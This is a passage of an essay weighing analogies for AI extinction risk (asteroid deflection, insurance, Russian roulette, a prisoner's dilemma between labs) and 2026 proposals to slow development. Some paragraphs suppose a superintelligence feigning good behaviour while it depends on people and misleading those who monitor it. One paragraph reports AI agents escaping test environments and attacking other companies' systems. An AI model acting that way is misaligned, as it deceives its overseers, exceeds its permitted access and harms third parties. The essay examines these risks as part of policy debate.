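Engineers have also moved an asteroid, Dimorphos, whereas Tegmark admits that safety researchers have "failed to develop a trustworthy plan" for superintelligence. This difference weakens his comparison less than it seems to, because nobody has tested a way to push an asteroid as large as the one that ended the reign of the dinosaurs. That asteroid was about 10 kilometers across, according to *Artificial superintelligence beyond our control poses great risk* (Acemoglu, 2021), which gives it roughly 300,000 times the volume of Dimorphos. People facing Tegmark's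 asteroid would have no proven method either, and most of them would take that as a reason to start early. But the lack of a proven method makes it very uncertain how much of the risk the effort would remove.

The benefits of AI are a bigger problem for the comparison. Nobody loses anything when an asteroid misses, so deflecting one costs little beyond the mission itself. In *Don't Look Up*, some people want to keep the asteroid because it is valuable, and Tegmark uses the joke against those who oppose slowing AI down. Yet he grants that superintelligence could bring huge benefits if its goals matched ours. The joke works in the film because the asteroid will clearly kill everyone. The danger from AI is disputed, and slowing it down would mean that many people give up something they have good reason to want.

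As with the aliens, people can't call off an asteroid, but they can stop building AI. Stopping needs no new technology, but it does require competing developers to cooperate. NASA could hit Dimorphos without asking anyone else to hold back, and one capable country could deflect a dangerous asteroid for the whole world. But a company that stops work on AI leaves its rivals free to continue. Tegmark, who was arguing for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, accepts that "No player can pause alone."

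Even with asteroids, people don't automatically treat a danger as shared. According to the Global Challenges Foundation, the places that 2024 YR4 might have hit lay in a band from the eastern Pacific across northern South America and the Atlantic to Africa and beyond. The American rules set no threshold for deflecting an asteroid that would do its damage outside the United States, and only recommend consulting other countries. Tegmark's comparison still holds up on this point, because an extinction-sized asteroid and a rogue superintelligence would both make everyone a victim.

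### Watching for checkpoints

Some critics of warnings about AI use asteroids to argue for a smaller response. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues in the magazine Noema, points out that a large asteroid could wipe us out, but governments spend relatively little on preventing an impact because it is improbable and money and attention are limited. The essay argues that extinction by a rogue AI likewise deserves some research, but not the status of a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

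Their asteroid might turn up someday, while Tegmark's is already on its way. Which is more like AI depends on how likely an AI disaster is. Toby Ord, whose estimates the economist Acemoglu reports, puts the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in a million for asteroids and comets and one in ten for AI. If Ord is right, spending little on asteroids is no reason to spend little on AI. Acemoglu thinks the risk from AI is far lower and would rather people talked about the jobs it is already destroying.

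Tegmark answers the complaint about limited attention by saying that nobody would keep quiet about an incoming asteroid because it distracted from climate change. This is a good answer if AI poses a similar threat, which his critics deny.

Richards and colleagues also argue that if AI ever did become a threat to our survival, we would see it coming. An AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligence would presumably want to keep us alive. That would change only if mines, shipping, power plants, chip factories and data center construction could all run without us. Automating them would take a long time, and each major step would be a checkpoint at which people could intervene. Letting AI control weapons of mass destruction would be another checkpoint, as would expanding AI's infrastructure, since people have to build the data centers.

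They consider the objection that a superintelligence could trick people into doing these things for it. They reply that the best protection is to address the scams and manipulation that AI already makes possible.

This is the best use critics have made of the asteroid comparison. It matches how space agencies behave, which is to watch first and save expensive measures until there is evidence that they are needed. These critics also accept that people should act if the danger becomes credible, and they name developments that would make it so, which few skeptics do.

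Their checkpoints are much vaguer than the asteroid thresholds. They don't specify how much of the economy AI would have to run before anyone should intervene, or who should intervene. The asteroid network knew that it had to issue a warning at 1 percent and where to send it.

### Signs that come too late

2024 YR4 stayed on its orbit while astronomers studied it, so they could calculate how much time they had. Tegmark thinks this might not be possible with AI. He relies on the mathematician I. J. Good's argument that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so it could build an even better one. Improvements that take human researchers years might then take weeks or hours. If so, the last chance to intervene could pass before any government had time to respond.

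Richards and colleagues would answer that factories and robots can't improve at that speed, because hardware, unlike software, can't copy itself. That is a reasonable argument about mines and power plants, but it is less reassuring about an AI that achieves its goals through persuasion, which doesn't require robots.

Their own argument also creates a difficulty. If a superintelligence understands that it needs us, it has a reason to behave well for as long as it needs us, whatever it intends to do later. Unlike an asteroid, it could mislead the people tracking it, so we could learn little from its good behavior before the checkpoint about what it would do afterward.

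People may also see a checkpoint and continue past it. Tegmark lists four things that people worried about superintelligence used to advise against: teaching AI to write code, connecting it to the internet, letting outside programmers build it into their own software, and starting an arms race. By April 2023 the industry had done all four because of commercial and competitive pressure. A fully automated chip factory would be very profitable, so companies would be under similar pressure to build one. A skeptic can reply that no catastrophe followed, so perhaps these were the wrong checkpoints, but companies hadn't decided that before they went ahead.

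### When it is better to wait

The threshold rule compares taking a precaution now with never taking it. The astronomers had a third option, to find out more before deciding.

Suppose an asteroid has a 3 percent chance of hitting Earth and would do $50 billion of damage if it did. A $600 million mission would prevent 90 percent of that damage on average. The mission's expected benefit is 0.03 × 0.9 × $50 billion, or $1.35 billion, which exceeds its cost, so under the threshold rule the mission should launch. But suppose two more months of observation, at almost no cost, would show for certain whether the asteroid will hit. If the mission would work just as well two months later, waiting saves $582 million on average, because there is a 97 percent chance that the mission will turn out to be unnecessary.

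The delay might make the mission less effective. Let r′ be the share of the risk that a precaution would still remove if people waited for the answer before taking it. Waiting is better if

(1 − p) × C > p × (r − r′) × L

The left side is the money that waiting saves if there is no danger, and the right side is the extra damage that waiting allows if the danger is real. In the example, waiting is better as long as the later mission would still prevent more than about 51 percent of the damage.

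The same formula can be applied to AI. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent and a precaution taken today would cut it to 5 percent.

| Cost of the precaution, as a share of the loss | Wait only if acting later would still remove at least |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 49.6% of the risk |
| 1% | 41% of the risk |
| 5% | 5% of the risk |

The cheapest precaution should go ahead now unless waiting would barely weaken it. The most expensive one can wait even if the delay would make it almost useless, because at a 10 percent risk it is barely worth taking at all. So there is a strong case for delaying a long halt to AI development but only a weak one for delaying safety research, and governments treat asteroids the same way.

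All of this assumes that waiting produces an answer. Astronomers could expect one, because each good observation narrowed the range of possible orbits. Years of good behavior by AI systems might leave experts as divided as they are now, and then waiting would only have delayed the decision. Some of the best evidence about more powerful AI also comes from building it, whereas watching an asteroid doesn't bring it closer. Waiting therefore adds to the risk if companies keep building in the meantime.

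So anyone waiting for more evidence needs to name that evidence, as the checkpoints begin to do for AI, and also needs a good reason to think that it will arrive in time and that someone will act on it. The space agencies had such a reason in February 2025.

Waiting for evidence also depends on having already funded the instruments that collect it. The radar telescope at Arecibo in Puerto Rico collapsed in December 2020. A radar specialist who spoke to Borzych thinks the telescope would probably have ruled out an impact by 2024 YR4 when the chance was still far below 1 percent.

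## Buying insurance against an unlikely disaster

Most people who insure a house expect it never to burn down, and they don't feel foolish when a year passes without a fire. Several writers defend spending on catastrophic risks in the same way. The comparison is aimed at people who think a disaster probably won't happen, so it is a natural reply to anyone who expects AI to turn out fine.

The astronomer Martin Rees has used the insurance analogy for years. In *The world in 2050 and beyond*, Rees (2014) calculated an insurance premium for asteroids "by multiplying probability by consequences" and concluded that reducing the risk is worth a billion dollars a year. Later in the lecture he discussed new technologies, including a computer that might come to treat humans as an encumbrance. He didn't calculate a premium for those, but he thought people working on extreme risks would justify their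 cost even if they lowered the chance of catastrophe only in the sixth decimal place. Rees also told the Academy of Achievement that society should pay a premium against climate change, and Research Professional News' *Repeated pandemics could 'grind down our civilisation' and lead to 'permanent setback'* reports that he wants it to pay a "big" one against pandemics.

The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner reasoned in much the same way about tsunamis. *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (Posner, 2006) supposes that a tsunami kills 250,000 people once a century, or 2,500 a year on average. Warning systems and public education would cost less than those deaths, so they are worth buying. Moving everyone away from the coast would save more lives, but in most places it would cost too much. Posner's *Coping with Catastrophic Risks*, published by Project Syndicate, adds that it is irrational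 to ignore a catastrophe just because it is unlikely.

*The Big One* (Parson, 2007) explains that Posner's book on the subject dealt with asteroids, particle accelerator accidents, climate change and bioterrorism. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh, has AI as one of its two main cases. Leigh observes that people insure against car accidents, sickness and burglary, yet societies "still rely too heavily on luck" when the whole species is at risk.

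As a parity argument, the comparison goes like this:

1. A household that expects no fire still buys fire insurance, and it is right to.
2. It is right because a fire would be ruinous and the premium is small.
3. An AI catastrophe would be ruinous too, and some precautions against it are cheap by comparison.
4. So we should pay for those precautions, even if we expect no catastrophe.

### Why people insure

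Fire insurance loses money for the average customer, because premiums have to cover the insurer's own costs as well as claims. Under the threshold rule, which compares averages, nobody should buy it. People who do are risk averse, meaning they accept a somewhat lower average outcome to avoid a very bad one.

Economists explain this by the fact that a dollar matters more to someone who has little. They often model this with logarithmic utility, which measures how well off people are by the logarithm of their wealth. The value of an extra dollar is then inversely proportional to the wealth a person already has.

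Take a household with $350,000, of which the house makes up $300,000, and suppose that the chance of losing the house to fire this year is 0.2 percent. The average loss is 0.002 × $300,000, or $600. The most the household would pay for full insurance follows in three steps:

1. Without insurance, its average utility is 0.998 × ln(350,000) + 0.002 × ln(50,000), or about 12.7618.
2. With full insurance at a premium P, it ends the year with 350,000 − P whether or not there is a fire, so its utility is ln(350,000 − P).
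3. The two are equal when 350,000 − P is about 348,640, so P is about $1,360.

The household would therefore pay more than twice its average loss. If an insurer charges $900, both sides gain. The insurer can offer this price because it has many customers, and their houses seldom burn in the same year. With 10,000 customers, it can expect about 20 fires a year and collects enough in premiums to cover 30. Viscusi and Zeckhauser, in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, note that advocates of insurance rely on this effect, since a loss does less harm when many people share it.

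Unlike the plane and asteroid analogies, the insurance analogy gives a reason to spend more than the threshold rule allows. But that reason depends on what an insurance policy does, and spending on AI safety does something different.

### What the premium buys

Fire insurance moves a household's money from years without a fire to the year the house burns down, when each dollar matters seven times as much. It doesn't make a fire less likely. After extinction, nobody would be left to make or receive a payment, so even an extremely cautious person would have no use for a policy that paid out then.

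Rees asks society to pay a premium on climate change "to reduce that risk". *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, a 1972 paper by the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker, distinguishes three ways to prepare for a loss. Market insurance pays compensation for the loss, self-insurance makes it smaller, and self-protection makes it less likely. A family self-insures when it keeps its valuables in a bank, and self-protects when it replaces old wiring.

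Most work on AI safety is self-protection, including research into making AI do what people intend and tests of new models before release. There is also some self-insurance, such as food stocks and backup power, which would help survivors of a lesser catastrophe but do nothing about extinction.

The difference affects how much a cautious person should spend. Under the threshold rule, halving a loss is worth as much as halving its probability, but the household in the example would pay about $970 to halve the damage from a fire and only about $680 to halve the chance of one.

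| What the household buys | Average saving | Most it would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Full insurance against a 0.2% chance of fire | $600 | $1,360 |
| Half the damage, at the same chance | $300 | $970 |
| A cut in the chance from 0.2% to 0.1% | $300 | $680 |
| A cut in the chance from 10% to 5% | $15,000 | $23,400 |
| A cut in the chance from 90% to 80% | $30,000 | $10,500 |

In the last row, the household would pay only about a third of what prevention saves on average. In *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion* (1985), Georges Dionne and Louis Eeckhoudt proved more generally that a more risk-averse person always spends more on making a loss smaller, but may spend less on making it less likely.

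When a fire is very likely, a cautious household would rather keep its money for afterward, because prevention can fail. If the house burns down anyway, the household has lost both the house and the money it spent on wiring, so spending on prevention makes the worst outcome worse. This matters much less when a fire is unlikely, so caution still raises spending in the rows at 0.2 and 10 percent.

The argument that sensible people are cautious, and that cautious people pay for protection, holds for extinction but not in general. Dionne and Eeckhoudt's cautious person holds money back because they would badly need it after the disaster, but money is worth nothing to anyone after extinction. The more someone dreads extinction compared with being somewhat poorer, the more they should spend on preventing it. Dionne and Eeckhoudt's result is a real problem only for someone who thinks a catastrophe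 is very likely and expects survivors who would need the money.

Insurance also differs from prevention in who benefits. A household that buys a policy gets the whole benefit, whatever the neighbors do. If one country pays to make AI safer, every other country benefits without paying, so each has a reason to leave it to the others. Leigh adds that the people with the most to lose are mostly not born yet and can't buy insurance.

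### What a fair premium would be

An insurer's fair premium is the average loss, p × L, which is how Rees got his figure of a billion dollars a year. That premium is fair for a policy that covers the whole loss, but prevention removes only a share r of the risk. Judged by average losses alone, a billion dollars a year is too much to spend on preventing asteroid impacts unless it would remove the entire danger.

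For AI, both p and r are uncertain. Leigh puts the annual chance of a house fire at about 1 in 300. Insurers can check that figure against their records, but nobody has such records for AI catastrophes. There is even less evidence about how much of the danger a given amount of spending would remove.

Jones built a model to see what follows from different guesses. A typical American divides each year's income between consumption and reducing the risk. At the end of a period, usually ten years, AI either kills everyone or it doesn't. Spending lowers the chance of extinction, but each dollar achieves less than the one before, and part of the risk stays however much people spend. If they spend x years' worth of GDP in total, the remaining risk is

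δ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^x]

Here δ is the risk if nobody spends anything to reduce it, φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, and ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would remove.

| Input | Main case | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with no spending (δ) | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share that money could ever remove (φ) | 50% | 0 to 100% |
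| Share of the removable part that one year's GDP removes (ξ) | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of a person's remaining life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

In the main case, the best level of spending in the model is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for a decade, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Halving either the initial risk or the value of a life reduces the spending level to 8.3 percent. If money could remove only a fifth of the risk, it falls to 5.9 percent. Giving some weight to one future generation raises it to 29.5 percent. These figures are high mainly because a life is valued at $10 million, about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year, so even a small cut in the risk of death is worth a lot. They don't depend only on the kind of caution about money that leads a household to buy insurance.

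Jones capped the risk at 2 percent in the simulations that averaged about 8 percent of GDP. When the cap was raised to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent, and the share of simulations in which the best amount was zero fell from 33 to 13 percent.

These recommendations look too high to me, even on Jones's own inputs. In the main case, spending a year's GDP would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 to each American. A year's GDP is about $86,000 per person, so the precaution fails the threshold rule by a wide margin. Yet the recommended spending is more than one and a half times a year's GDP.

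The March 2025 version of the paper seems to mix its units. It counts a decade's income as one unit but measures the value of life in single years of consumption, which makes prevention look about ten times as valuable as it should over a ten-year period. The 8 percent average comes from the same formula, so it is probably too high as well.

A simpler calculation still supports a lot of spending. According to Gilson, one percent of GDP is more than $310 billion a year. That is roughly $9,000 per American over ten years. At $10 million per life, this spending is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 0.09 percentage points, for example from 1 percent to 0.91 percent. If the risk is 10 percent, removing a hundredth of it would be more than enough. This counts only American lives, although everyone else would benefit too.

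Nobody knows whether $310 billion a year would achieve that, and it may be far more than researchers could use well. The first few billion might also do much more good than the rest. Jones told Gilson that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and suggested taxing the chips that run AI to help pay for safety research. His more modest conclusion, that spending should be much higher than it is now, doesn't depend on the model.

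### When the premium is a pause

The most common objection to the insurance comparison is that some people use it to justify measures that sacrifice far more than an insurance premium does. The household's $1,360 premium is about 0.4 percent of its wealth. If an insurer charged $30,000 a year for the same policy, the household should refuse, even though the house might still burn down. Critics say that halting AI development is like the $30,000 policy, because it would delay or forgo most of AI's potential benefits. Rees accepts the general point and calls it "the hidden cost of saying no".

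How much a pause is worth depends heavily on how risk averse people are. In slides from November 2025, Jones (2025) considers an AI that would raise economic growth to 10 percent a year but might, once, kill everyone. A person with logarithmic utility, like the household, would accept a risk of up to 33 percent. People who are moderately more risk averse would accept 2 percent or less, because extra wealth soon stops mattering much to them. Jones remarks that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen TV, and that people who already live well would rather have more years of life. (If AI also halved death rates, even they would accept a risk of about 25 percent.)

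Under the formula by which the household would pay double for fire insurance, it would also accept a one in three chance of extinction in order to get rich. Some readers will take that as a reason to distrust the formula. Either way, we can't decide whether to pause just from knowing that people are risk averse, because the answer depends on how risk averse they are.

The reply to the complaint is that research and monitoring cost far less than a pause and cause very little delay. Posner's tsunami example illustrates this well. Moving every coastal town inland would be absurd, but that doesn't weaken the case for sirens.

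Even a cheap insurance policy is worth buying only if it would pay out. Hubinger said that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Someone who doubts that research will produce one in time may compare the research to a policy from a bankrupt insurer and see a pause as the only protection worth having. That person needs to argue separately that research will fail and that a pause would work, because the analogy with fire insurance supports neither claim.

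### What insurers did about AI

In 2025 and 2026, many insurers tried to take on less AI risk. Large companies including AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American asked regulators to let them limit what they pay for claims arising from AI systems such as chatbots, according to S&P Global. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Their definition of generative AI covers any system trained on data that can create "content or responses", according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) reports that Berkley wrote its own exclusion and called it "absolute".

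In July, Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported that insurers were filing more AI exclusions, but that nobody yet knew how widely they would use them. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) found 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force by August. But *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI in September, which leaves customers and insurers to argue about each claim. A few companies see an opportunity, including the startup Testudo, which sells cover for AI risks.

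By October the industry also had to think about AI agents that act without instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and attacked other companies' systems. Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that experts were unsure whether ordinary policies cover losses from such agents. John Doyle, the head of Marsh, an insurance broker that earns its money by arranging cover, warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty". He said there had been very few claims so far, but he wanted to understand how the risks add up across customers. Thousands of businesses may rely on the same AI model, and if it fails they could all lose money at once.

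These exclusions concern lawsuits and business losses, and an insurer may exclude even a small risk because it has no records from which to set a price, so they aren't evidence that AI may kill everyone. But they do remove a possible incentive for safety. Ehrlich and Becker showed that insurance can encourage people to prevent losses if careful customers pay less. An insurer that excludes AI altogether can't use lower premiums to encourage AI companies to test their models better.

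Such insurance still couldn't compensate anyone for extinction. Commenters on *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI* debate a proposal to charge AI developers for the risk while everyone is still alive. One argues that OpenAI could avoid paying now by offering humanity a slightly larger share of the universe's resources if superintelligence goes well, since even an extra 1 percent would be worth far more than $100 billion. But under that offer, a company whose AI killed everyone would never have to pay.

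## Russian roulette played with other people's lives

Stuart Russell objects that AI companies are gambling with everyone's lives, whereas a household that skips fire insurance gambles mostly with its own house. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said that governments were letting private companies "essentially play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". He called this "a total dereliction of duty", Courthouse News reported. On the podcast The Diary of a CEO, he said that the companies were playing "without our permission", according to the summary in TeamDay's *Stuart Russell*.

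In ordinary Russian roulette, a player puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, holds the gun to their own head and pulls the trigger. The chance of dying is one in six, or 16.7 percent. Russell's comparison can be read as a parity argument: nobody may play this game with the gun to a stranger's head, AI companies are doing something similar to all of us, and so governments should stop them as they would stop the player.

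The lawyer Tam Hunt and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy made the comparison earlier, in the Nautilus article *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023). They argue that controlling a superintelligence would require people to predict its choices, explain them and check the explanations. Nobody, they say, can do this reliably for a mind far beyond their own. They conclude that even an attempt at safer AI is roulette "with a live round in almost every chamber", and they want development to pause.

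Their version is mainly a claim about danger. If five of the six chambers are loaded, even willing players shouldn't play, so it hardly matters who gave permission. Anyone who doubts that controlling AI is impossible can reject this version. Russell's version can hold even if the danger is much lower, because he objects that the people whose lives are at stake haven't given permission.

### Counting the chambers

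TeamDay reports that Russell cited Dario Amodei as putting the risk of extinction at 25 percent and Elon Musk as putting it at 30 percent. Amodei's 25 percent was the top of his range, and he meant a catastrophe for civilization, not necessarily extinction. Here are these and some earlier estimates, each shown as a revolver with a single bullet.

| Estimate | Chance | One bullet in |
|---|---|---|
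| Musk | 30% | about 3 chambers |
| Amodei | 10 to 25% | 4 to 10 chambers |
| Hinton | 10 to 20% | 5 to 10 chambers |
| Russian roulette | 16.7% | 6 chambers |
| Median AI researcher, 2023 | 5 or 10%, depending on the wording | 20 or 10 chambers |
| Median superforecaster, 2022 | about 0.4% | about 250 chambers |

The estimates cover different disasters and time spans, so any comparison is rough. One in six is close to the estimates of several prominent people in AI, and well above what the surveys found.

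The comparison still works when the chance of death is much lower than one in six. Someone who pointed a 250-chamber revolver at a sleeping stranger and pulled the trigger for money would be committing a serious crime, even though the stranger had a 99.6 percent chance of being unharmed. By contrast, a climber who sets out alone for a summit that kills one in six of those who try it may be foolish, but most people would let the climber go. So most of the outrage at Russell's picture comes from one person imposing a risk on another. Disputes about surveys therefore matter less here than in the plane analogy, where they could affect whether a valuable trip is worth the danger.

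AI development differs from Russian roulette in at least two ways. Russian roulette produces nothing useful, while AI might cure diseases, which is why Nick Bostrom prefers to compare AI development to risky surgery. Developers may also be able to reduce the risk of disaster by spending longer on safety, whereas the odds in Russian roulette are fixed.

### Who agreed to the risk

Suppose a rich eccentric offers $1,000 to anyone who pulls the trigger of a revolver with 20,000 chambers and one bullet. If a life is worth $10 million, the expected loss is $500.

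A player who aims at their own head bears the risk and keeps the money. If the player thinks the money is worth the risk, other people have little ground to object. Someone who badly needs $1,000 may reasonably accept worse odds than a neighbor would.

A player who wants to aim at a friend needs the friend's agreement. The friend might agree for $600, which leaves both of them better off on average. A friend with small children might ask for $5,000, in which case the game doesn't happen. If the gun is aimed at several friends, the most reluctant one in effect sets the odds, because any of them can leave. Their agreement counts only if they know how many chambers the gun has and are free to refuse.

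If the player aims at a sleeping stranger, the player gains $1,000 and the stranger loses $500 on average. The total is positive, so the shot passes the threshold rule. But nobody has found out how much the stranger would want to be paid to take the risk, and the stranger gets nothing for bearing it. The player also has a motive to believe that the gun is safer than it is. People therefore demand much better odds when they can't ask the person at risk, and they usually expect that person to get some benefit.

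Russell thinks we are all in the stranger's position. The case is unusual because the developers would die too, which gives them some reason to be careful. But they would also get a large share of the money and credit if things went well. Their willingness to risk their own lives isn't evidence that anyone else is willing.

### The driver who asks

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines that you are in a taxi with two close relatives when a drawbridge ahead starts to rise. The driver asks whether to jump it, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing all four of you, and you say no.

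Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI was about to release GPT-5. Nobody knew the probability of a catastrophe in Altman's case, far more was at stake, and Altman hadn't asked the people he might be endangering. Häggström thinks each of these differences obliges Altman to be more careful than the driver.

He is right about the asking, but the larger stakes don't clearly help him, because they are larger on both sides. Five minutes is worth next to nothing. A 1 percent risk of death comes to $100,000 at the usual value of a life, and some people might expect more than that from a technology that cured most diseases. (GPT-5 came out that August without ending the world. That proves little, since most pulls of the trigger in roulette end with a click.)

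Physicists risked everyone's lives without asking when they tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, because they hadn't fully ruled out that it would set fire to the atmosphere. A year later, three of them judged in a report that this was very unlikely, but still called further work on the question "highly desirable". OpenAI did something similar in 2023. It judged that GPT-4 probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, called for more research, and released the model.

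Häggström also discusses how much risk would be acceptable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept in order to get advanced AI, and puts his own at 2 percent, partly because AI might save us from other dangers. Häggström won't name a figure for himself, but he thinks the present risk is in double digits and far too high. He warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. At 2 percent per release, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive after 35 releases. (With a six-chamber revolver, it takes four pulls.)

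A Faust parameter is the highest risk that one person would accept. A 2 percent chance that all eight billion people die amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and Aaronson's willingness to accept that risk for himself doesn't settle whether anyone may impose it on the rest of us.

### From everyone's consent to a majority's

In medicine, informed consent means that doctors explain the risks and the patient can refuse. Häggström asks whether Altman needs informed consent from everyone whose life he risks, and raises a difficulty from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. If everyone has a veto, one person can block any project that affects everybody, and technological progress would stop. Without a veto, people can't opt out, so Hansson thinks it is wrong to call the arrangement informed consent.

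Häggström therefore sets the medical idea aside and asks for "democratically legitimate collective consent". This would require elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, and in 2025 he saw neither. In his 2026 blog post *Full speed ahead!*, he concedes that asking for literally everyone's consent amounts to a ban, and says it is reasonable to ask instead for the consent of "a solid majority of the world's population".

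The retreat is sensible, but it changes the argument. If 60 percent of the world said yes, the other 3.2 billion people would still face a risk they had not accepted, which puts them in the stranger's position and not the friend's. A vote gives them a fair procedure, like the one a country uses to build a nuclear plant over a minority's objections, but a fair procedure can't justify every risk. Hardly anyone would accept that 60 of the 100 passengers on a bus may vote to play Russian roulette with everyone on board. So Häggström needs a limit on the risk as well as a vote, and the limit he has given is vague.

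There are no world elections, either, and children couldn't vote in one. But even a rough version of his demand would be a serious obstacle for the companies, because polls he cites suggest that most people in the West want to slow the race to superintelligence.

### Risks that people impose every day

In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker objects that people constantly endanger one another without asking. A driver on the way to work may run someone over, and someone chatting with a friend may pass on the flu. Decker concludes that pointing out a risk to other people's lives can't settle the argument, because people still have to discuss how large the risk is.

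The driving example refutes the principle that nobody may ever endanger others without permission. Häggström doesn't hold that principle, and grants that he adds a minuscule risk of global catastrophe whenever he crosses a street. Russell doesn't need it either, because roulette differs from driving in more than the odds. Drivers endanger each other about equally, and nearly everyone benefits from the roads. Drivers also have to pass a test, obey speed limits and pay for the harm they do. Someone who thinks building superintelligence is more like driving should be able to say what test its developers have to pass.

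Decker's point does succeed against the view that a lack of permission alone makes it wrong to impose a risk, because a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction wouldn't require a vote.

People also never agreed to give up the benefits AI might bring. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A patient with such a disease might accept a risk from AI that a healthy 20-year-old would refuse, and a ban would impose the younger person's choice on both.

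One reply is that killing people is worse than failing to save them, and that the sleeping stranger has no duty to join a gamble for someone else's benefit. This is a strong reply to a company that acts on its own, but a weaker defense of a ban, because a government that forbids a cure is also doing something to the patient. In a fair vote, people would therefore have to consider the harms of both building and waiting. Häggström requires a majority for building but not for waiting, so he needs a reason to treat waiting as the default. The obvious reason is that people who wait can still build later, while extinction is irreversible, but building later won't help patients who die in the meantime.

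### Two companies that would both rather stop

A traveler who distrusts a plane can stay safe by not boarding, but an AI company that stops is still in danger if its rivals continue. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this using the game theory term for a situation in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

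Suppose companies A and B each decide whether to stop or continue, and the leaders of each count a catastrophe as a loss of 100 points (an invented number).

- If both stop, there is no risk, and each earns 10 points from the products it already has.
- If only one continues, it takes the whole market and earns 30 points, while the other earns nothing. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, which costs each of them 10 points on average.
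- If both continue, they share the market and earn 10 points each, but they cut corners to keep up with each other. The risk rises to 15 percent and costs each of them 15 points.

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | A 10, B 10 | A −10, B 20 |
| A continues | A 20, B −10 | A −5, B −5 |

If B stops, A gets 20 by continuing and 10 by stopping. If B continues, A gets −5 by continuing and −10 by stopping. A therefore continues in either case, and so does B. Each ends up with −5 when both could have had 10 by stopping, even though both companies know the risk and neither wants to run it. The table leaves out the losses of the rest of humanity, who would face the same 15 percent risk.

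A penalty of more than 10 points for continuing would make stopping the better choice whatever the rival does, because continuing never gains a company more than 10 points over stopping.

A higher risk can also change it. Suppose one company continuing alone creates a 25 percent risk, the top of Amodei's range, and two continuing together create a 30 percent risk. Continuing alone now earns 5 points, less than the 10 from a joint stop, so neither company would want to break an agreement that it trusted the other to keep. Each would still continue if it expected the other to, because continuing would earn it −20 points and stopping would earn it −25. At this level of risk, the companies don't need a fine to make them stop, but each needs good evidence that the other has stopped.

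How quickly each company would find out that the other had resumed also matters. If A can see within weeks that B has resumed, B gains only a short lead and loses the agreement. But if the first company to reach superintelligence wins permanently, the threat that the other will resume later may not deter either company.

There are more than two developers, and Axios reports that American companies and officials fear China would take the lead if the United States slowed down alone. Häggström answers that China's leaders are unlikely to be more eager than America's to destroy the world. If so, China faces much the same choice as company B, and an agreement with China would need the same kind of evidence.

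### Proposals to slow the race

In June 2026 Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would only change who was ahead. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic thought a credible slowdown would need several leading companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each to be able to verify that the others had stopped. Felstead (2026) pointed out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, might prevent this. In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary. According to Fortune (2026), the signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

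Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", objecting to both the race and the lack of permission. He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". He called this a gamble "that should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (its internal chat). He was hopeful about agreements between American companies, but thought preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and that Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development.

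Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*. By September 12 both he and Altman had called for a slowdown, as Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reported. Amodei's essay proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like its employees have. Anthropic committed to this whatever its rivals did.
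2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei doesn't want to halt training. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Now, he says, an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the odds in the roulette analogy aren't fixed, and the companies can improve them before taking the gamble.

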